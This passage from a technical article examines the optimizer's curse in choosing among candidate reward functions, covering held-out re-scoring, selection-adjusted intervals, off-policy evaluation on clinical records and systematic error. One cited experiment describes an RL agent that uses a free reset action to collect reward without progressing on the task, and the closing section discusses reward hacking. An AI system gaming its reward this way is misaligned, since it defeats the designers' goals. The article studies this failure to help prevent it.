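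Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023), in *Inference on Winners*, found a similar loss in simulations based on JOBSTART, a trial of job training for American school dropouts at 13 sites. Choosing the best site using half the data lowered the chosen programme's average effect on earnings by $514, or more than 26%. In the running example, the loss is 18% of the gain. In the normal model, the loss cannot exceed 29% of the gain, because halving the data at most doubles the variance of the scores.

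If more data are available, it is better to choose on all 100 pairs and then collect new ones to evaluate the winner. With 400 fresh pairs, the standard error is about 0.025, which may still be too large to decide between the winner and the hand-written reward function. On average, the winner is 0.028 worse, and the designer would need about 1,300 fresh pairs for that gap to equal two standard errors.

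The first score is still useful after re-estimation, but simply pooling the two sets brings back part of the bias. Suppose the winner scores 0.725 on the first 100 pairs and 0.64 on 400 fresh ones. The pooled accuracy is 0.657, and pooling in this way overstates by about 0.012 on average, a fifth of the original overstatement. The earlier section showed that the prior acts like 100 extra pairs with an accuracy of 0.60. Including those as well gives

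(100 × 0.60 + 100 × 0.725 + 400 × 0.64) / 600 = 0.648,

with a standard error of about 0.020 instead of 0.025. A designer who doubts the prior should report the fresh 0.64 on its own.

### Re-scoring several finalists

The top scorer on 100 pairs is often not the best candidate, so the designer may want to re-score the top four on 400 fresh pairs. The winner of this second round has an average true value of about 0.676, compared with 0.662 for the first-round winner. But its fresh score is again the highest of several noisy scores, so it overstates the true value by about 0.014 on average. If all four finalists had the same true value, the overstatement would be 0.026.

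This second curse is smaller than the first because there are fewer candidates and less noise, but it still inflates the second-round winner's fresh score to an average of 0.690, which makes the winner look as good as the hand-written function at 0.69. To report an unbiased figure, the designer needs a third set of pairs, used only to score the final winner.

| Plan | Judged pairs | Winner's true value | Average error of the report | Typical error |
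|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose and report on the same 100 | 100 | 0.662 | +0.062 | 0.074 |
| Choose on 50, report on the other 50 | 100 | 0.651 | 0 | 0.071 |
| Choose on 100, report on 400 fresh pairs | 500 | 0.662 | 0 | 0.025 |
| Pick four on 100, then choose and report on 400 fresh pairs | 500 | 0.676 | +0.014 | 0.027 |
| The same, then report on 400 more | 900 | 0.676 | 0 | 0.025 |

The last two plans lead to the same candidate and have nearly the same typical error. Collecting the 400 judgements in the third set is worthwhile if a bias of 0.014 could change the decision, or if the designer will report many such results and the bias would accumulate.

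Testing finalists one at a time until one passes is also selection. Suppose the designer re-scores the top candidate, rejects it if it fails to beat 0.69, and moves on to the next. A candidate with a true accuracy of 0.66 passes on 400 pairs about 12% of the time. With five such candidates and independent errors, the chance that at least one passes is about 46%.

### Repeated splits

The result of a single split depends on which pairs happen to land in each half. In cross-fitting, the designer chooses a candidate on the first half and evaluates it on the second, then swaps the halves and averages the two estimates. Repeated splitting does this for many random divisions, choosing again each time.

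Every step that uses the data has to happen inside the split. If the designer picks four finalists on all 100 pairs and then splits those pairs to choose among the four, both halves include the lucky results that helped the finalists get picked. Different splits may also choose different candidates, so the average over splits describes the procedure of choosing on half the data, not any one candidate. In the running example, this estimate averages 0.651, slightly below the 0.662 of the candidate the designer would choose on all 100 pairs.

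*Valuing Winners* compares cross-fitting with several other corrections in simulated experiments with two treatments. Cross-fitting gave the least biased estimate of the chosen treatment's value when the treatments were equal or moderately different. When they differed by 0.8 standard deviations of individual outcomes, the uncorrected estimate did best, probably because selection then introduces little bias and choosing on half the data picks the worse treatment more often. Choosing on all the data picked the right treatment most often at every difference tested. Corrections also tend to make the estimate more variable, so a designer who removes the bias may no longer be able to tell whether the winner beats the existing option.

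*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces SIREN, a repeated-split method for systems that search over prompts or programs. SIREN starts after the search has ended and the shortlist of candidates is fixed, and it uses evaluation items that the search did not use. It divides these items in half ten times. Each time, it uses one half to set a weight for each candidate and the other to estimate the weighted average of their accuracies. It then averages the estimates over the ten splits.

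SIREN computes its confidence interval by randomly reweighting the items and calculating how the estimate would change. The calculation includes both ways an item can affect the estimate, through the held-out accuracies and through the candidates' weights. An ordinary interval for the winner omits the effect through the weights. Repeating the splits makes the result depend less on any one split, but it doesn't add new items, so the sampling error of the whole set remains.

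Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. They used 11 language models, two search methods and four search budgets, and compared each reported accuracy with a reference calculated from 100,000 random splits. The figures below are average differences from that reference, in percentage points.

| Questions and search method | Highest score | One split | Ten splits, top scorer each time | SIREN |
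|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | +3.06 | +1.48 | +2.25 | −0.01 |
| Mathematics, DSPy | +1.43 | −0.37 | +0.67 | −0.05 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | +1.73 | +1.17 | +0.08 |
| Law, DSPy (a prompt-tuning toolkit) | +1.01 | +0.43 | +0.08 | −0.20 |

SIREN looks far better than the alternatives, but the reference uses SIREN's own weighting rule. Each candidate's weight is proportional to e raised to its score, so a candidate that scores 0.725 gets only 13% more weight than one that scores 0.60. In the running example, this rule would give about 0.60, close to the pool's mean, whereas the top scorer is worth 0.662. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the differences in the table combine estimation error with differences between the rules.

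Comparing the first and third columns is more useful to a designer who will train on the top scorer. Both rules pick the top scorer, but only the third column estimates its accuracy on separate items. The highest score is 0.7 to 0.9 points above the ten-split figure in all four rows. That gap includes the small loss from choosing on half the items, so the overstatement itself was probably a little under a point. SIREN's rule can be made to favour the top scorer more strongly, but its theory requires weights that change smoothly with the scores. In a controlled test with nearly tied candidates, coverage of 95% intervals fell to 89.8% when the rule always picked the top scorer, but stayed between 93.7% and 96.0% with smooth weights.

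### Using one held-out set many times

A held-out set stops being fresh once its results influence what the designer does next. If the designer scores 20 equally good candidates on the same 400 pairs and reports the best score, that score overstates the candidate's true score by about 0.047. This is the ordinary optimizer's curse, and the designer can calculate its size because the number of candidates is known.

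The overestimate can be much larger when each new candidate depends on earlier results. If a designer tests 100 reward functions that order pairs at random, the best scores about 0.56 on 400 pairs. If the designer then reverses every function that scored below 0.50 and combines all 100 by majority vote, the combination scores about 0.65 on the same pairs, although its true accuracy is still 0.50. After the reversals, the functions tend to match the labels slightly more than half the time by chance, and the vote combines these small advantages.

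To limit this, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) proposed Thresholdout in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. The analyst can use the held-out set only through a program, which compares a candidate's average result on the working data with its average on the held-out data. If the two are close, the analyst learns only that they are close. If they are not, the analyst receives a figure with random noise added. Each answer therefore reveals little about the held-out items, which makes it hard to fit later candidates to them.

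The number of questions that Thresholdout can answer grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as the number of overfitted candidates grows no faster than the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) treats the limit on overfitted candidates as a weakness of the method. A designer can't work out from these growth rates how many questions 400 pairs will support.

A simpler argument by Dwork and colleagues gives a numerical bound. There are at most 2^k possible sequences of k yes-or-no answers, and each sequence leads to one next candidate. The chance of a misleading result is therefore at most 2^k times the chance for a candidate fixed in advance. With 400 pairs, a standard bound limits the chance of overstating a fixed candidate's accuracy by 0.10 or more to about 0.03%. The bound rises to about 1% after five answers and 34% after ten, which is too weak to be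 useful. A designer who plans to use a held-out set more than once should use it to answer only a few yes-or-no questions and not look at the scores.

Unrestricted reuse produced misleading gains in Hu and Tang's loops even when they started from an already good instruction. Averaged over four runs per task, the reported gains after 20 rounds with the same 16 selection items were 12.5 points on question sorting and 14.1 on bank messages, while held-out accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points. The 64-item audit described earlier avoids the problem because the loop never receives its result.

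### Intervals that account for the choice

Without fresh data, the designer can still calculate a confidence interval that accounts for the selection. The ordinary 95% interval, the winner's score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, contains the winner's true value only about 80% of the time in the running example. Andrews and colleagues found coverage just below 82% in the JOBSTART simulations.

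The conditional interval accounts for the fact that the winner's score must exceed the runner-up's. Given the runner-up's score, the winner's score follows a normal distribution with everything below that cutoff removed. The interval contains the true values for which the observed score would not be unusually high or low in this distribution. If the runner-up is far behind, the cutoff has little effect and the interval is close to the ordinary one. If the two scores are close, the winner could have a much lower true value and have happened to score just above the cutoff, so the interval extends far downwards.

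A projection interval is simpler. It widens the intervals for all 16 candidates until they are all correct together 95% of the time, so the winner's interval must be correct at least that often. The hybrid interval applies the conditional method but rules out true values outside a slightly wider projection interval. If the winner scores 0.725 in the running example and the runner-up 0.69, the intervals are as follows:

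| 95% interval | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Conditional | 0.45 | 0.82 |
| Projection | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Hybrid | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| 400 fresh pairs, if the fresh score is 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.71 |

The conditional interval has a stronger guarantee. It contains the true value in 95% of the searches that a given candidate wins, while the projection and hybrid intervals do so in 95% of all searches. Andrews and colleagues recommend the hybrid interval unless someone needs the stronger guarantee, which can make the interval much wider. When they chose neighbourhoods by estimated economic mobility in 50 American commuting zones, hybrid intervals averaged 3.58 percentile points wide and conditional ones 21.46. In simulations based on the same data, intervals from shrinkage with a normal prior contained the true value between 1% and just over 80% of the time, depending on the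 zone, partly because the true values were not normally distributed.

The intervals from all four methods that use only the original scores contain the hand-written function's 0.69, so none of them would settle whether the winner beats it. In simulations in *Valuing Winners*, the hybrid intervals were also wider than necessary. In *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026) shorten the interval by adding randomness to the choice, which then uses up less of the information in the scores. They report choices nearly as good as taking the top scorers outright. *Locally Simultaneous Inference* (2022) also covers designers who keep every candidate above a threshold and want intervals that hold for all of them.

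JOBSTART shows why it is useful to calculate how much of a disappointment selection can explain. The training centre in San Jose raised earnings by more than $6,500 over two years, but when the government tried to copy the programme at 12 new sites, the estimated effect was −$1,135. San Jose was so far ahead of the other original sites that the conditional and hybrid corrections for the winner's curse changed its estimate by at most $3. The forecasts for the new sites contained only positive values, so Andrews and colleagues conclude that the effect really was different there. They had to reconstruct the original standard errors, but these would have to be at least 1.72 times larger to change the conclusion.

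### A reward search with three sets of seeds

Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, separated the search, the choice among finalists and the final test in a search for reward functions. The candidates were not programs written by a language model. Each consisted of 12 numbers that describe four needs of an agent in a small grid world, which it meets by seeing a new view, picking up an object, dropping one, or operating a door or box. Each need has a weight, an amount by which the event relieves it, and a rate at which it grows back. The reward at each step is the drop in

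V = sum over needs of weight × (level of need)²,

and the agent also receives the task's own reward.

Metoyer compared two searches with 120 candidates each. Random search drew all its candidates in advance. CMA-ES, an evolutionary method, drew 12 generations of ten and moved its sampling distribution toward the candidates that scored well. Scoring each candidate required full training runs in a simulator, with three seeds on each of two tasks. The score was the average success rate throughout training, so it favored fast learning as well as good final policies.

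Each search's three best candidates were then trained on 10 fresh seeds per task, and the best of the three went on to a final test with 20 more seeds. The final figures are averages of the two tasks' published means.

| Finalist | Search score | Ten fresh seeds | Change | Final test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES, candidate 92 | 0.707 | 0.587 | −0.120 | |
| CMA-ES, candidate 113 | 0.692 | 0.596 | −0.096 | 0.593 |
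| CMA-ES, candidate 94 | 0.676 | 0.497 | −0.179 | |
| Random search, candidate 57 | 0.610 | 0.632 | +0.022 | 0.581 |
| Random search, candidate 116 | 0.584 | 0.626 | +0.042 | |
| Random search, candidate 103 | 0.510 | 0.619 | +0.108 | |

All three CMA-ES finalists scored higher than all three random-search finalists during the search, but that order reversed on fresh seeds. Re-scoring also changed which CMA-ES candidate scored highest. It added 120 training runs to the 1,440 in the search, an increase of 8%.

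The scores fell by about as much as the optimizer's curse would make them fall. The variation between seeds in the final test implies a standard error of nearly 0.06 for a three-seed score of candidate 113. If 20 equally good candidates were scored with that much noise, the highest score would be about 0.1 too high. CMA-ES concentrates its later candidates around a few good ones, so many of them are probably similarly good.

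The curse predicts a smaller fall for random search than for CMA-ES, because most of random search's candidates were poor. Their average search score was about 0.14, compared with 0.38 for CMA-ES, so fewer of them could have won by luck. But with the curse alone, the top three should still have fallen a little on average, and all of them rose. Metoyer suggests that the fresh seeds may have differed from the search seeds in difficulty, and that differences between processors added noise, but didn't test either explanation. All the candidates in one generation or batch shared their seeds, so an easy or hard set of seeds could move a whole group of scores together.

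The final test shows why the second score was not enough. Candidate 57 had the highest of three close scores on ten fresh seeds, but its score fell by 0.051 in the final test. Choosing the best of three equally good finalists would explain about 0.02 of that drop, and the rest could be due to chance. Candidate 113 fell by only 0.003 and finished slightly ahead of candidate 57, but the planned comparisons showed no clear advantage for it on either task.

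Metoyer also tested both winners on a task not used in the search, in which the agent has to find a key in one of several rooms. Candidate 113 scored 0.457 and candidate 57 scored 0.298, a clear difference, although the ten-seed scores had favoured candidate 57. Training on the task's own reward alone scored 0.004. A hand-designed reward that gave credit for the key and the locked door scored 0.768 and solved the task with all 20 seeds, while candidate 113 solved it with four. Testing with fresh seeds on the original tasks could not have predicted these results, because it estimates performance only on those tasks.

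For the last test, Metoyer gave the agent a free action that sets all its needs to zero. Candidate 113 gives reward for any drop in the needs, so the agent could earn reward with this action without making progress on the task. Before running the test, Metoyer calculated that using the action at the start of an episode would earn the candidate's full reward, about 0.64, and predicted that learning would collapse. On one of the two original tasks, the score fell from 0.829 without the action to 0.136 with it, and the number of seeds that solved the task fell from 20 of 20 to four. Training with no added reward had scored 0.286 on the same task.

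The search environment had no such action, so the fault would not have appeared on any number of fresh seeds from it. Metoyer recommends adding exploits that a designer can anticipate, such as a reset, to the environments used to compare the candidates.

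## Scores estimated from logged data

Metoyer could rerun the simulator for fresh results, but a hospital cannot treat the same patients twice. A designer who has nothing but stored records uses some of them to train one policy for each candidate reward function. Off-policy evaluation then uses other records to estimate how patients would have fared under each policy. These scores are much noisier for some candidates than for others, because the noise depends on how often the clinicians did what the new policy would do.

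### One outcome for every candidate

The designer has to score all the policies on the same outcome, such as survival. Off-policy evaluation can estimate the average of any number the designer can calculate for each patient, including a candidate's own reward, but each candidate's reward has its own units, so those averages can't be compared directly.

Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, tried 14 reward designs on the records of 44,894 stroke patients. With a standard reward based mainly on disability after three months, the trained policy's estimated gain over physicians was 0.0069 (p = 0.048). Adding a penalty for early deterioration raised the gain to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002), which remains significant after correcting for testing 14 designs. But the two gains are measured with different rewards, so the increase doesn't show that the second policy treats patients better.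 When Rhee subtracted the part of the reward that patients' condition at admission predicted, the gain fell to 0.0025, too small to distinguish from zero.

### Importance weights and effective sample size

Suppose the log contains 320 patients, and each had five decisions about whether to give a drug. The clinicians gave it half the time, and the new policy would give it 90% of the time. Importance weighting estimates survival under the new policy in three steps:

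1. For each decision, divide the new policy's probability of the recorded choice by the clinicians' probability of it. The ratio is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 if the patient got the drug and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 if not.
2. Multiply the patient's five ratios to get a weight.
3. Average survival over all the patients, using these weights.

On average, the log would look like this:

| Times the patient got the drug | Patients | Weight of each | Share of total weight |
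|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 18.9 | 59% |
| 4 | 50 | 2.10 | 33% |
| 3 | 100 | 0.23 | 7% |
| 2 or fewer | 160 | 0.03 or less | 1% |

Ten patients account for 59% of the weight. If two more of those ten had died, the estimated survival rate would be 12 percentage points lower.

The effective sample size measures this concentration:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

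*Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (2019) describes the effective sample size as the number of full-information examples that the log provides about the new policy. If all the weights are equal, it is the number of patients. Here it is 27, so the standard error of a survival rate near 80% is about 0.08, compared with 0.02 for 320 equally weighted patients. The effective sample size shrinks with each additional decision because the ratios multiply. With ten decisions per patient, the designer would need about 3,800 patients to get an effective sample size of 27.

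An estimate for a policy that always gives the drug would use only the ten patients who got it every time, since the others would have zero weight. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) warned that few sepsis patients get any weight, which makes the estimates unreliable. In Rhee's more recent study, the effective sample size was 0.21% of the patients, or about 94 people. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) chose not to train a language model directly on weighted outcomes from sepsis records, partly because the weights can become concentrated on a few patients.

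The average in step 3 can be calculated in two ways. Dividing the weighted sum by the number of patients gives an unbiased estimate if the clinicians' probabilities are right, but a few large weights can push the estimated survival rate above 100%. Dividing by the sum of the weights, called weighted importance sampling, keeps the estimate between 0% and 100% and makes it less variable, but biases it. Nie, Flet-Berliac and colleagues (2022) point out in *Data-Efficient Pipeline for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Limited Data* that with a single patient, the weight cancels and the estimate is that patient's outcome, whatever the new policy would have done. The bias shrinks toward zero as the log grows.

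Both versions also depend on the clinicians' probabilities, which the designer usually has to estimate from the same records.

### Why barely covered policies win

Suppose we train one policy on each of 16 candidate reward functions. Eight of the policies stay close to what the clinicians did. Each has a true survival rate of 0.80 and an effective sample size of 400, so its score has a standard error of 0.02. The other eight depart further from what the clinicians did. Each has a true survival rate of 0.75 and an effective sample size of 30, so its score has a standard error of about 0.08.

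If the errors are independent and normal, one of the worse policies gets the top score about three-quarters of the time. The top-scoring policy scores about 0.87 on average, but its true survival rate averages about 0.76. The designer would do better to pick any of the eight policies close to the clinicians' practice.

A policy can also score well because the log contains no evidence against it. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) gives the example of a policy that never treats critically ill patients. Clinicians almost always treat them, so the weights of these patients' records tend toward zero. Most of the deaths then drop out of the average, and the policy gets a high estimated value even though it would kill people.

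### Heavy-tailed noise and larger pools

Each weight is a product of many ratios, so a few weights can be enormous. The scores then have heavy-tailed noise, meaning very large errors are much more common than under a normal distribution.

In the simplest example, most errors are small and a few are huge. As in the running example, the candidates' true values have a spread of 0.05, and 98% of the scores have noise of 0.05. The other 2%, for policies that the log barely covers, have noise of 0.50. The table gives the winner's expected true gain over the pool mean.

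| Candidates | All noise 0.05 | 2% of candidates with noise 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.062 | 0.056 |
| 100 | 0.089 | 0.046 |
| 1,000 | 0.115 | 0.009 |

When about 20 of 1,000 candidates have very noisy scores, one of them almost always gets the top score, so the winner is barely better than a random pick.

Shrinkage would fix the problem by pulling these noisy scores almost all the way to the mean if the designer knew which they were, but the designer can't always tell from the log. In the drug example with ten decisions, patients who got the drug all ten times should carry 35% of the weight, yet a log of 320 patients has a 73% chance of containing no such patients. Without them, the remaining weights would look more even than they should, and the calculated standard error would be too small.

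### Fitted values and doubly robust estimates

Fitted Q-evaluation avoids importance weights by using a model that predicts a patient's outcome if the patient gets a certain treatment now and the new policy makes all later decisions. The designer first fits the model to the recorded outcomes for the last decision, then works backward. At each earlier decision, the target is the model's prediction for the patient's next state, with the new policy choosing the treatment. The policy's score is the average prediction at the first decision.

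The estimate varies less than a weighted average does because all the patients contribute to the fit. Its bias is likely to be worst for treatments the clinicians rarely gave, since the log has few examples of them.

The designer should fit this model separately from training. Training also produces predictions, called Q-values. A policy usually picks the treatments with the highest Q-values, so the optimizer's curse applies and the Q-values of the chosen treatments tend to be too high. In about 450 training runs, Rhee found that estimates taken directly from the training Q-values were 5 to 131 times as large as those from fitted Q-evaluation. Rhee also cites a 2021 study by Tang and Wiens in which fitted Q-evaluation estimates had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the policies' true values, compared with less than 0.3 for the training Q-values.

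A doubly robust estimate starts from the model and uses the weights to correct it. For a single decision,

score = average of [prediction under the new policy + weight × (recorded outcome − prediction for the recorded treatment)].

If the model predicts a survival rate of 0.85, but outcomes fall short of the model's predictions by a weighted average of 0.04, the score is 0.81. According to *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, this estimate is unbiased if the weights are correct, however inaccurate the model is. It is also unbiased if the model is correct.

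The correction still uses the weights, so it also depends on the effective sample size, as *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) notes. A good model only makes the weighted quantities smaller. If the model explains half the variance in survival, the standard error in the drug example falls from about 0.08 to 0.055.

Neither method removes the optimism from learning and evaluating a policy on the same patients. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) tested this for policies that choose who gets a limited treatment, and found that the ordinary doubly robust estimate overstated the learned policy's value. Fitting only the outcome model on separate data can make this worse, because an overfitted outcome model partly masks the lucky outcomes that shaped the policy. To avoid the optimism, the policy itself has to be learned on data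 that isn't used to evaluate it.

### Choosing by a lower confidence bound

*Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that, with a fixed amount of data, only a pessimistic estimator can reduce the upward bias of the highest estimate. The usual pessimistic rule is to choose the candidate with the highest lower confidence bound, which is the estimated score minus a multiple of its standard error.

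The next table uses a multiple of 1.645, which gives a one-sided 95% bound. For the shrunken scores, the pool has a mean of 0.80 and a true spread of 0.04.

| Policy | Score | Standard error | Lower bound | Shrunken score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.748 | 0.816 |
| Y | 0.83 | 0.02 | 0.797 | 0.824 |
| Z | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.767 | 0.800 |

The raw scores favour X, while the lower bounds and the shrunken scores both favour Y.

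The case for the lower bound is a short argument like the proof of the curse. Let W be the policy with the highest bound and B the truly best policy. If all the bounds hold, then

true value of W ≥ bound of W ≥ bound of B.

The designer therefore loses at most the gap between B's true value and B's bound. As *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains, this guarantee requires the log to cover one good policy well. Choosing by raw score, by contrast, requires good coverage of every policy, because any badly covered one could score highest by chance.

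The argument assumes that all the bounds hold at once. To guarantee this 95% of the time with 16 candidates, the designer would need a margin of 2.73 standard errors instead of 1.645. The bounds must also hold when a few weights are enormous, and bounds based on a normal distribution may not. *Improved Offline Contextual Bandits with Second-Order Bounds* (2025) constructs a bound for non-negative values with no upper limit. The method considers bets against each possible average and rejects the average if a gambler would have won an implausible amount.

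The rule favours policies close to past behaviour, so it will usually miss the best treatment if clinicians rarely give it. A policy that copies the clinicians exactly gives every patient a weight of 1, so it has the largest possible effective sample size. X would have to score about 0.93 to beat Y. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes part of the rule's success in a simple example to its reliance on common choices in the logged data, where the most common option was also the best.

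Shrinkage is less conservative than the lower bound. If Y were not in the pool, the lower bound would select Z, but shrinkage would select X, because it treats a poorly measured policy as probably average and does not penalise it for being uncertain. If the prior is right, X is better than Z by 0.016 on average. But if policies that depart far from the clinicians' practice average 0.75, as in the earlier example, the estimate for X should shrink toward 0.75, which gives 0.776 and makes Z the better choice. Shrinkage therefore relies most on the prior for the policies with the least relevant data in the log. The lower bound doesn't need a prior, but it is a poor forecast because it is deliberately too low for most policies.

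Other methods also limit the departure from past behaviour. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) trades a policy's estimated value against the chance that a later test on separate data will show a significant improvement. In Pei and colleagues' system, a language model trained to imitate clinicians proposes treatments, and a value model picks among them. Their doubly robust estimate of the gain over clinicians was 0.214 (95% interval 0.091 to 0.300). Picking among proposals also produced fewer ratios extreme enough to need capping than choosing the treatment with the highest predicted value did.

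### Experiments on choosing policies

Nie and colleagues compared ways of choosing among up to 540 combinations of a training algorithm and its settings. Their method splits the records in half at random, trains a policy with every combination on one half, and estimates its value on the other. It repeats this five times, picks the combination with the highest average estimate, and retrains it on all the records. A reward designer could do the same with candidate reward functions. Comparing 16 candidates this way would take 80 training runs.

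In a simulated sepsis task with 1,000 patients, the policy chosen with five splits had a true return of 6.75, compared with 7.86 for the best available policy. The policy chosen with two splits returned 2.40, and the one chosen with ordinary five-fold cross-validation returned −1.92. A single split did worst of the approaches compared, partly because one half of the data may contain very few successful treatments to learn from or test on.

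Choosing by a lower bound also did poorly, and Nie and colleagues suggest that the bound was too conservative. But they calculated it by resampling only the validation patients, with one fixed training set, so the bound didn't account for how results vary with the training split. The result is weak evidence against lower bounds in general. A limitation of their own method is that the final policy is trained on all the records, which leaves none to estimate its value.

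In practice, a designer may use logged data only to make a shortlist for a live trial. Kiyohara, Kishimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation*, argue that average accuracy is then a poor way to judge an estimator. One that undervalues good policies and one that overvalues bad policies can have the same average error, but the second puts harmful policies on the shortlist. They propose this measure for a shortlist of k policies:

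(best true value on the shortlist − value of the existing policy) / standard deviation of the true values on the shortlist.

The experiments covered five estimators on seven simulated tasks, with ten candidate policies and 10,000 logged trajectories each time. No estimator was best everywhere, and the doubly robust ones did not consistently beat the simpler ones. In 59 of 70 trials, the new measure, with k = 5, ranked a different estimator first than the usual comparison did, which measures only the value lost by the top choice. The new measure is flawed because the standard deviation also rises when one policy on the shortlist is exceptionally good. For medicine, the true value of the worst policy on the shortlist may be more useful.

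### How medR chooses a reward for clinical data

*medR* applies automated reward design to sepsis treatment, ventilator settings and dialysis doses. A language model selects a few important measurements by majority vote over repeated queries, and clinicians check the selection. The model then writes 20 candidate reward functions for each task. The functions reward improvement in a health score, give less weight to older measurements, and penalize higher doses.

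*medR* scores the candidates on what the clinicians did, without training a policy on each one. It adds up each candidate's rewards along every patient's record and calculates three correlations with the total:

- The survival score is the correlation with a mix of survival and stable organ function.
- The confidence score is higher when the candidate gives less reward to records with out-of-date measurements.
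- The competence score is the correlation with improvement in health after subtracting a charge for the dose.

*medR* then discards every candidate that another candidate beats on at least one score without losing on any. From the rest, it chooses the one closest to the best possible values of all three scores. This choice doesn't use importance weights, so it avoids their noise. But even if a reward function matches the outcomes of past treatment, a policy trained on it can still be bad.

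The patients are split into four groups: 70% for training the policies, and 10% each for choosing the reward, testing the policies and testing the reward. For dialysis, with 857 patients, about 86 are available for choosing among 20 candidates. A correlation of 0.60 on 86 patients has a standard error of about 0.07, so if 20 equally good candidates were compared on one score, the highest result would be about 0.13 too high. Using three scores, and the same patients for all the candidates, should reduce this overestimate.

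With this split, the final estimates of the policies' values come from patients who were not used to choose the reward, so luck in the choice should not inflate them. The comparison of reward functions is weaker evidence, because *medR* compares its rewards with the alternatives on the same three scores it used to choose them. Using new patients removes the noise, but *medR* chose its reward to do well on these scores, and the competing rewards were not chosen that way. The paper defends the reuse on the grounds that the scores are not a training objective, though choosing the best of 20 candidates is still a form of optimisation.

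*medR* compares the final policies using weighted importance sampling and a single reward written by DeepSeek-R1, a language model it did not use for the candidate rewards. This judges all the policies by the same standard, although that standard is not survival. The table shows the estimates for the GPT-4 version of *medR*.

| Task | Clinicians | Best competing reward | *medR* |
|---|---|---|---|
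| Sepsis | −54.50 | −13.12 | −12.37 |
| Ventilation | −56.94 | −20.72 | −18.96 |
| Dialysis | −87.61 | −34.95 | −34.73 |

The paper describes these results as improvements of 77.3%, 66.7% and 60.3% over clinicians. These percentages depend on where zero falls on the reward scale. Adding 100 points to every patient's total would raise the 77.3% to 93% without changing any treatment. *medR*'s 95% intervals also overlap with those of the best competing reward in all three tasks, so the choice of reward may have made little difference.

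The paper calls weighted importance sampling unbiased, but the developers of the AI Clinician, an earlier system for sepsis treatment, acknowledge in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) that it may be biased. The sepsis records cover up to 72 hourly decisions, and *medR*'s policy picks the clinicians' exact combination of doses in only about 26% of hours. Most of the weight could therefore fall on very few of the roughly 750 test patients, and a reader would need the effective sample size to know how far to trust the narrow interval of −13.12 to −11.63.

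## Errors that more data of the same kind do not remove

More test patients would narrow *medR*'s intervals, but they would not show whether its reward measures what matters to patients. If it does not, the error is systematic and remains however many patients are added. Choosing the highest score favours candidates whose systematic error raises their score, just as it favours lucky ones.

Whether an error counts as systematic depends on what the designer varies when repeating the scoring. Cardenoso and Caarls used the same training seed throughout their searches. On a task where a robot arm opens a cabinet, the reward functions from ten searches led the arm to keep the drawer open an average of 36% of the time on that seed, but only 15% on four new seeds. The new seeds exposed a problem that repeated scoring on the old seed would have missed. But if the simulated drawer slides more easily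 than a real one, testing on more seeds will not reveal it. Similarly, more records from one hospital do little to improve estimates of the effects of treatments that its clinicians almost never give.

### The running example with systematic error

So far in the running example, a candidate's true value has been its accuracy on an unlimited supply of preference pairs. From here on, it is how well a policy trained with it does, converted to the same scale. Accuracy on unlimited pairs then equals the true value plus a systematic error. Suppose these errors average zero across candidates, have a standard deviation of 0.04, and are unrelated to the true values and the noise.

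The scores now have a standard deviation of √(0.05² + 0.05² + 0.04²) = 0.081, so the expected top score among 16 candidates is 0.60 + 0.081 × 1.77 = 0.743. The lead of 0.143 divides in proportion to the variances:

| Part of the score | Variance | Share of the winner's lead |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.0025 | 0.054 |
| Noise | 0.0025 | 0.054 |
| Systematic error | 0.0016 | 0.035 |

The expected overstatement is 0.089. Perfect held-out re-estimation removes the 0.054 due to noise but leaves the 0.035 due to systematic error, because fresh pairs of the same kind have the same systematic error. On average, the winner's score falls to 0.689, but its true value is 0.654.

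Shrinkage does not remove systematic error either. Subtracting the noise variance from the variance of the scores leaves 0.0041, which includes the variance of the systematic errors as well as that of the true values. The winner's score therefore shrinks to 0.689, the same value that re-estimation gives. This agreement is good evidence about the noise but no evidence about the systematic error.

Using more pairs to choose the candidate gives a better winner but a larger remaining error, because with less noise, systematic error accounts for more of the difference between candidates. With unlimited pairs, the winner's true value would average 0.669, and its score would still be 0.044 too high.

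The remainder also grows with the pool, because κ(N) multiplies every part of the winner's lead:

| Candidates | Winner's true value | Average score on fresh pairs | Remaining overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.632 | 0.652 | 0.020 |
| 16 | 0.654 | 0.689 | 0.035 |
| 100 | 0.677 | 0.727 | 0.049 |
| 1,000 | 0.700 | 0.764 | 0.064 |

By contrast, an error common to all the candidates would add the same amount to the overstatement at every pool size.

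### Regressional Goodhart and reward hacking

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people optimise for it. In its regressional form, a score consists of the goal plus something else, so choosing by the score selects for both. This mechanism produces the whole overstatement of 0.089, and the optimizer's curse is the overstatement itself. The mechanism still works without noise, as in the case with unlimited pairs.

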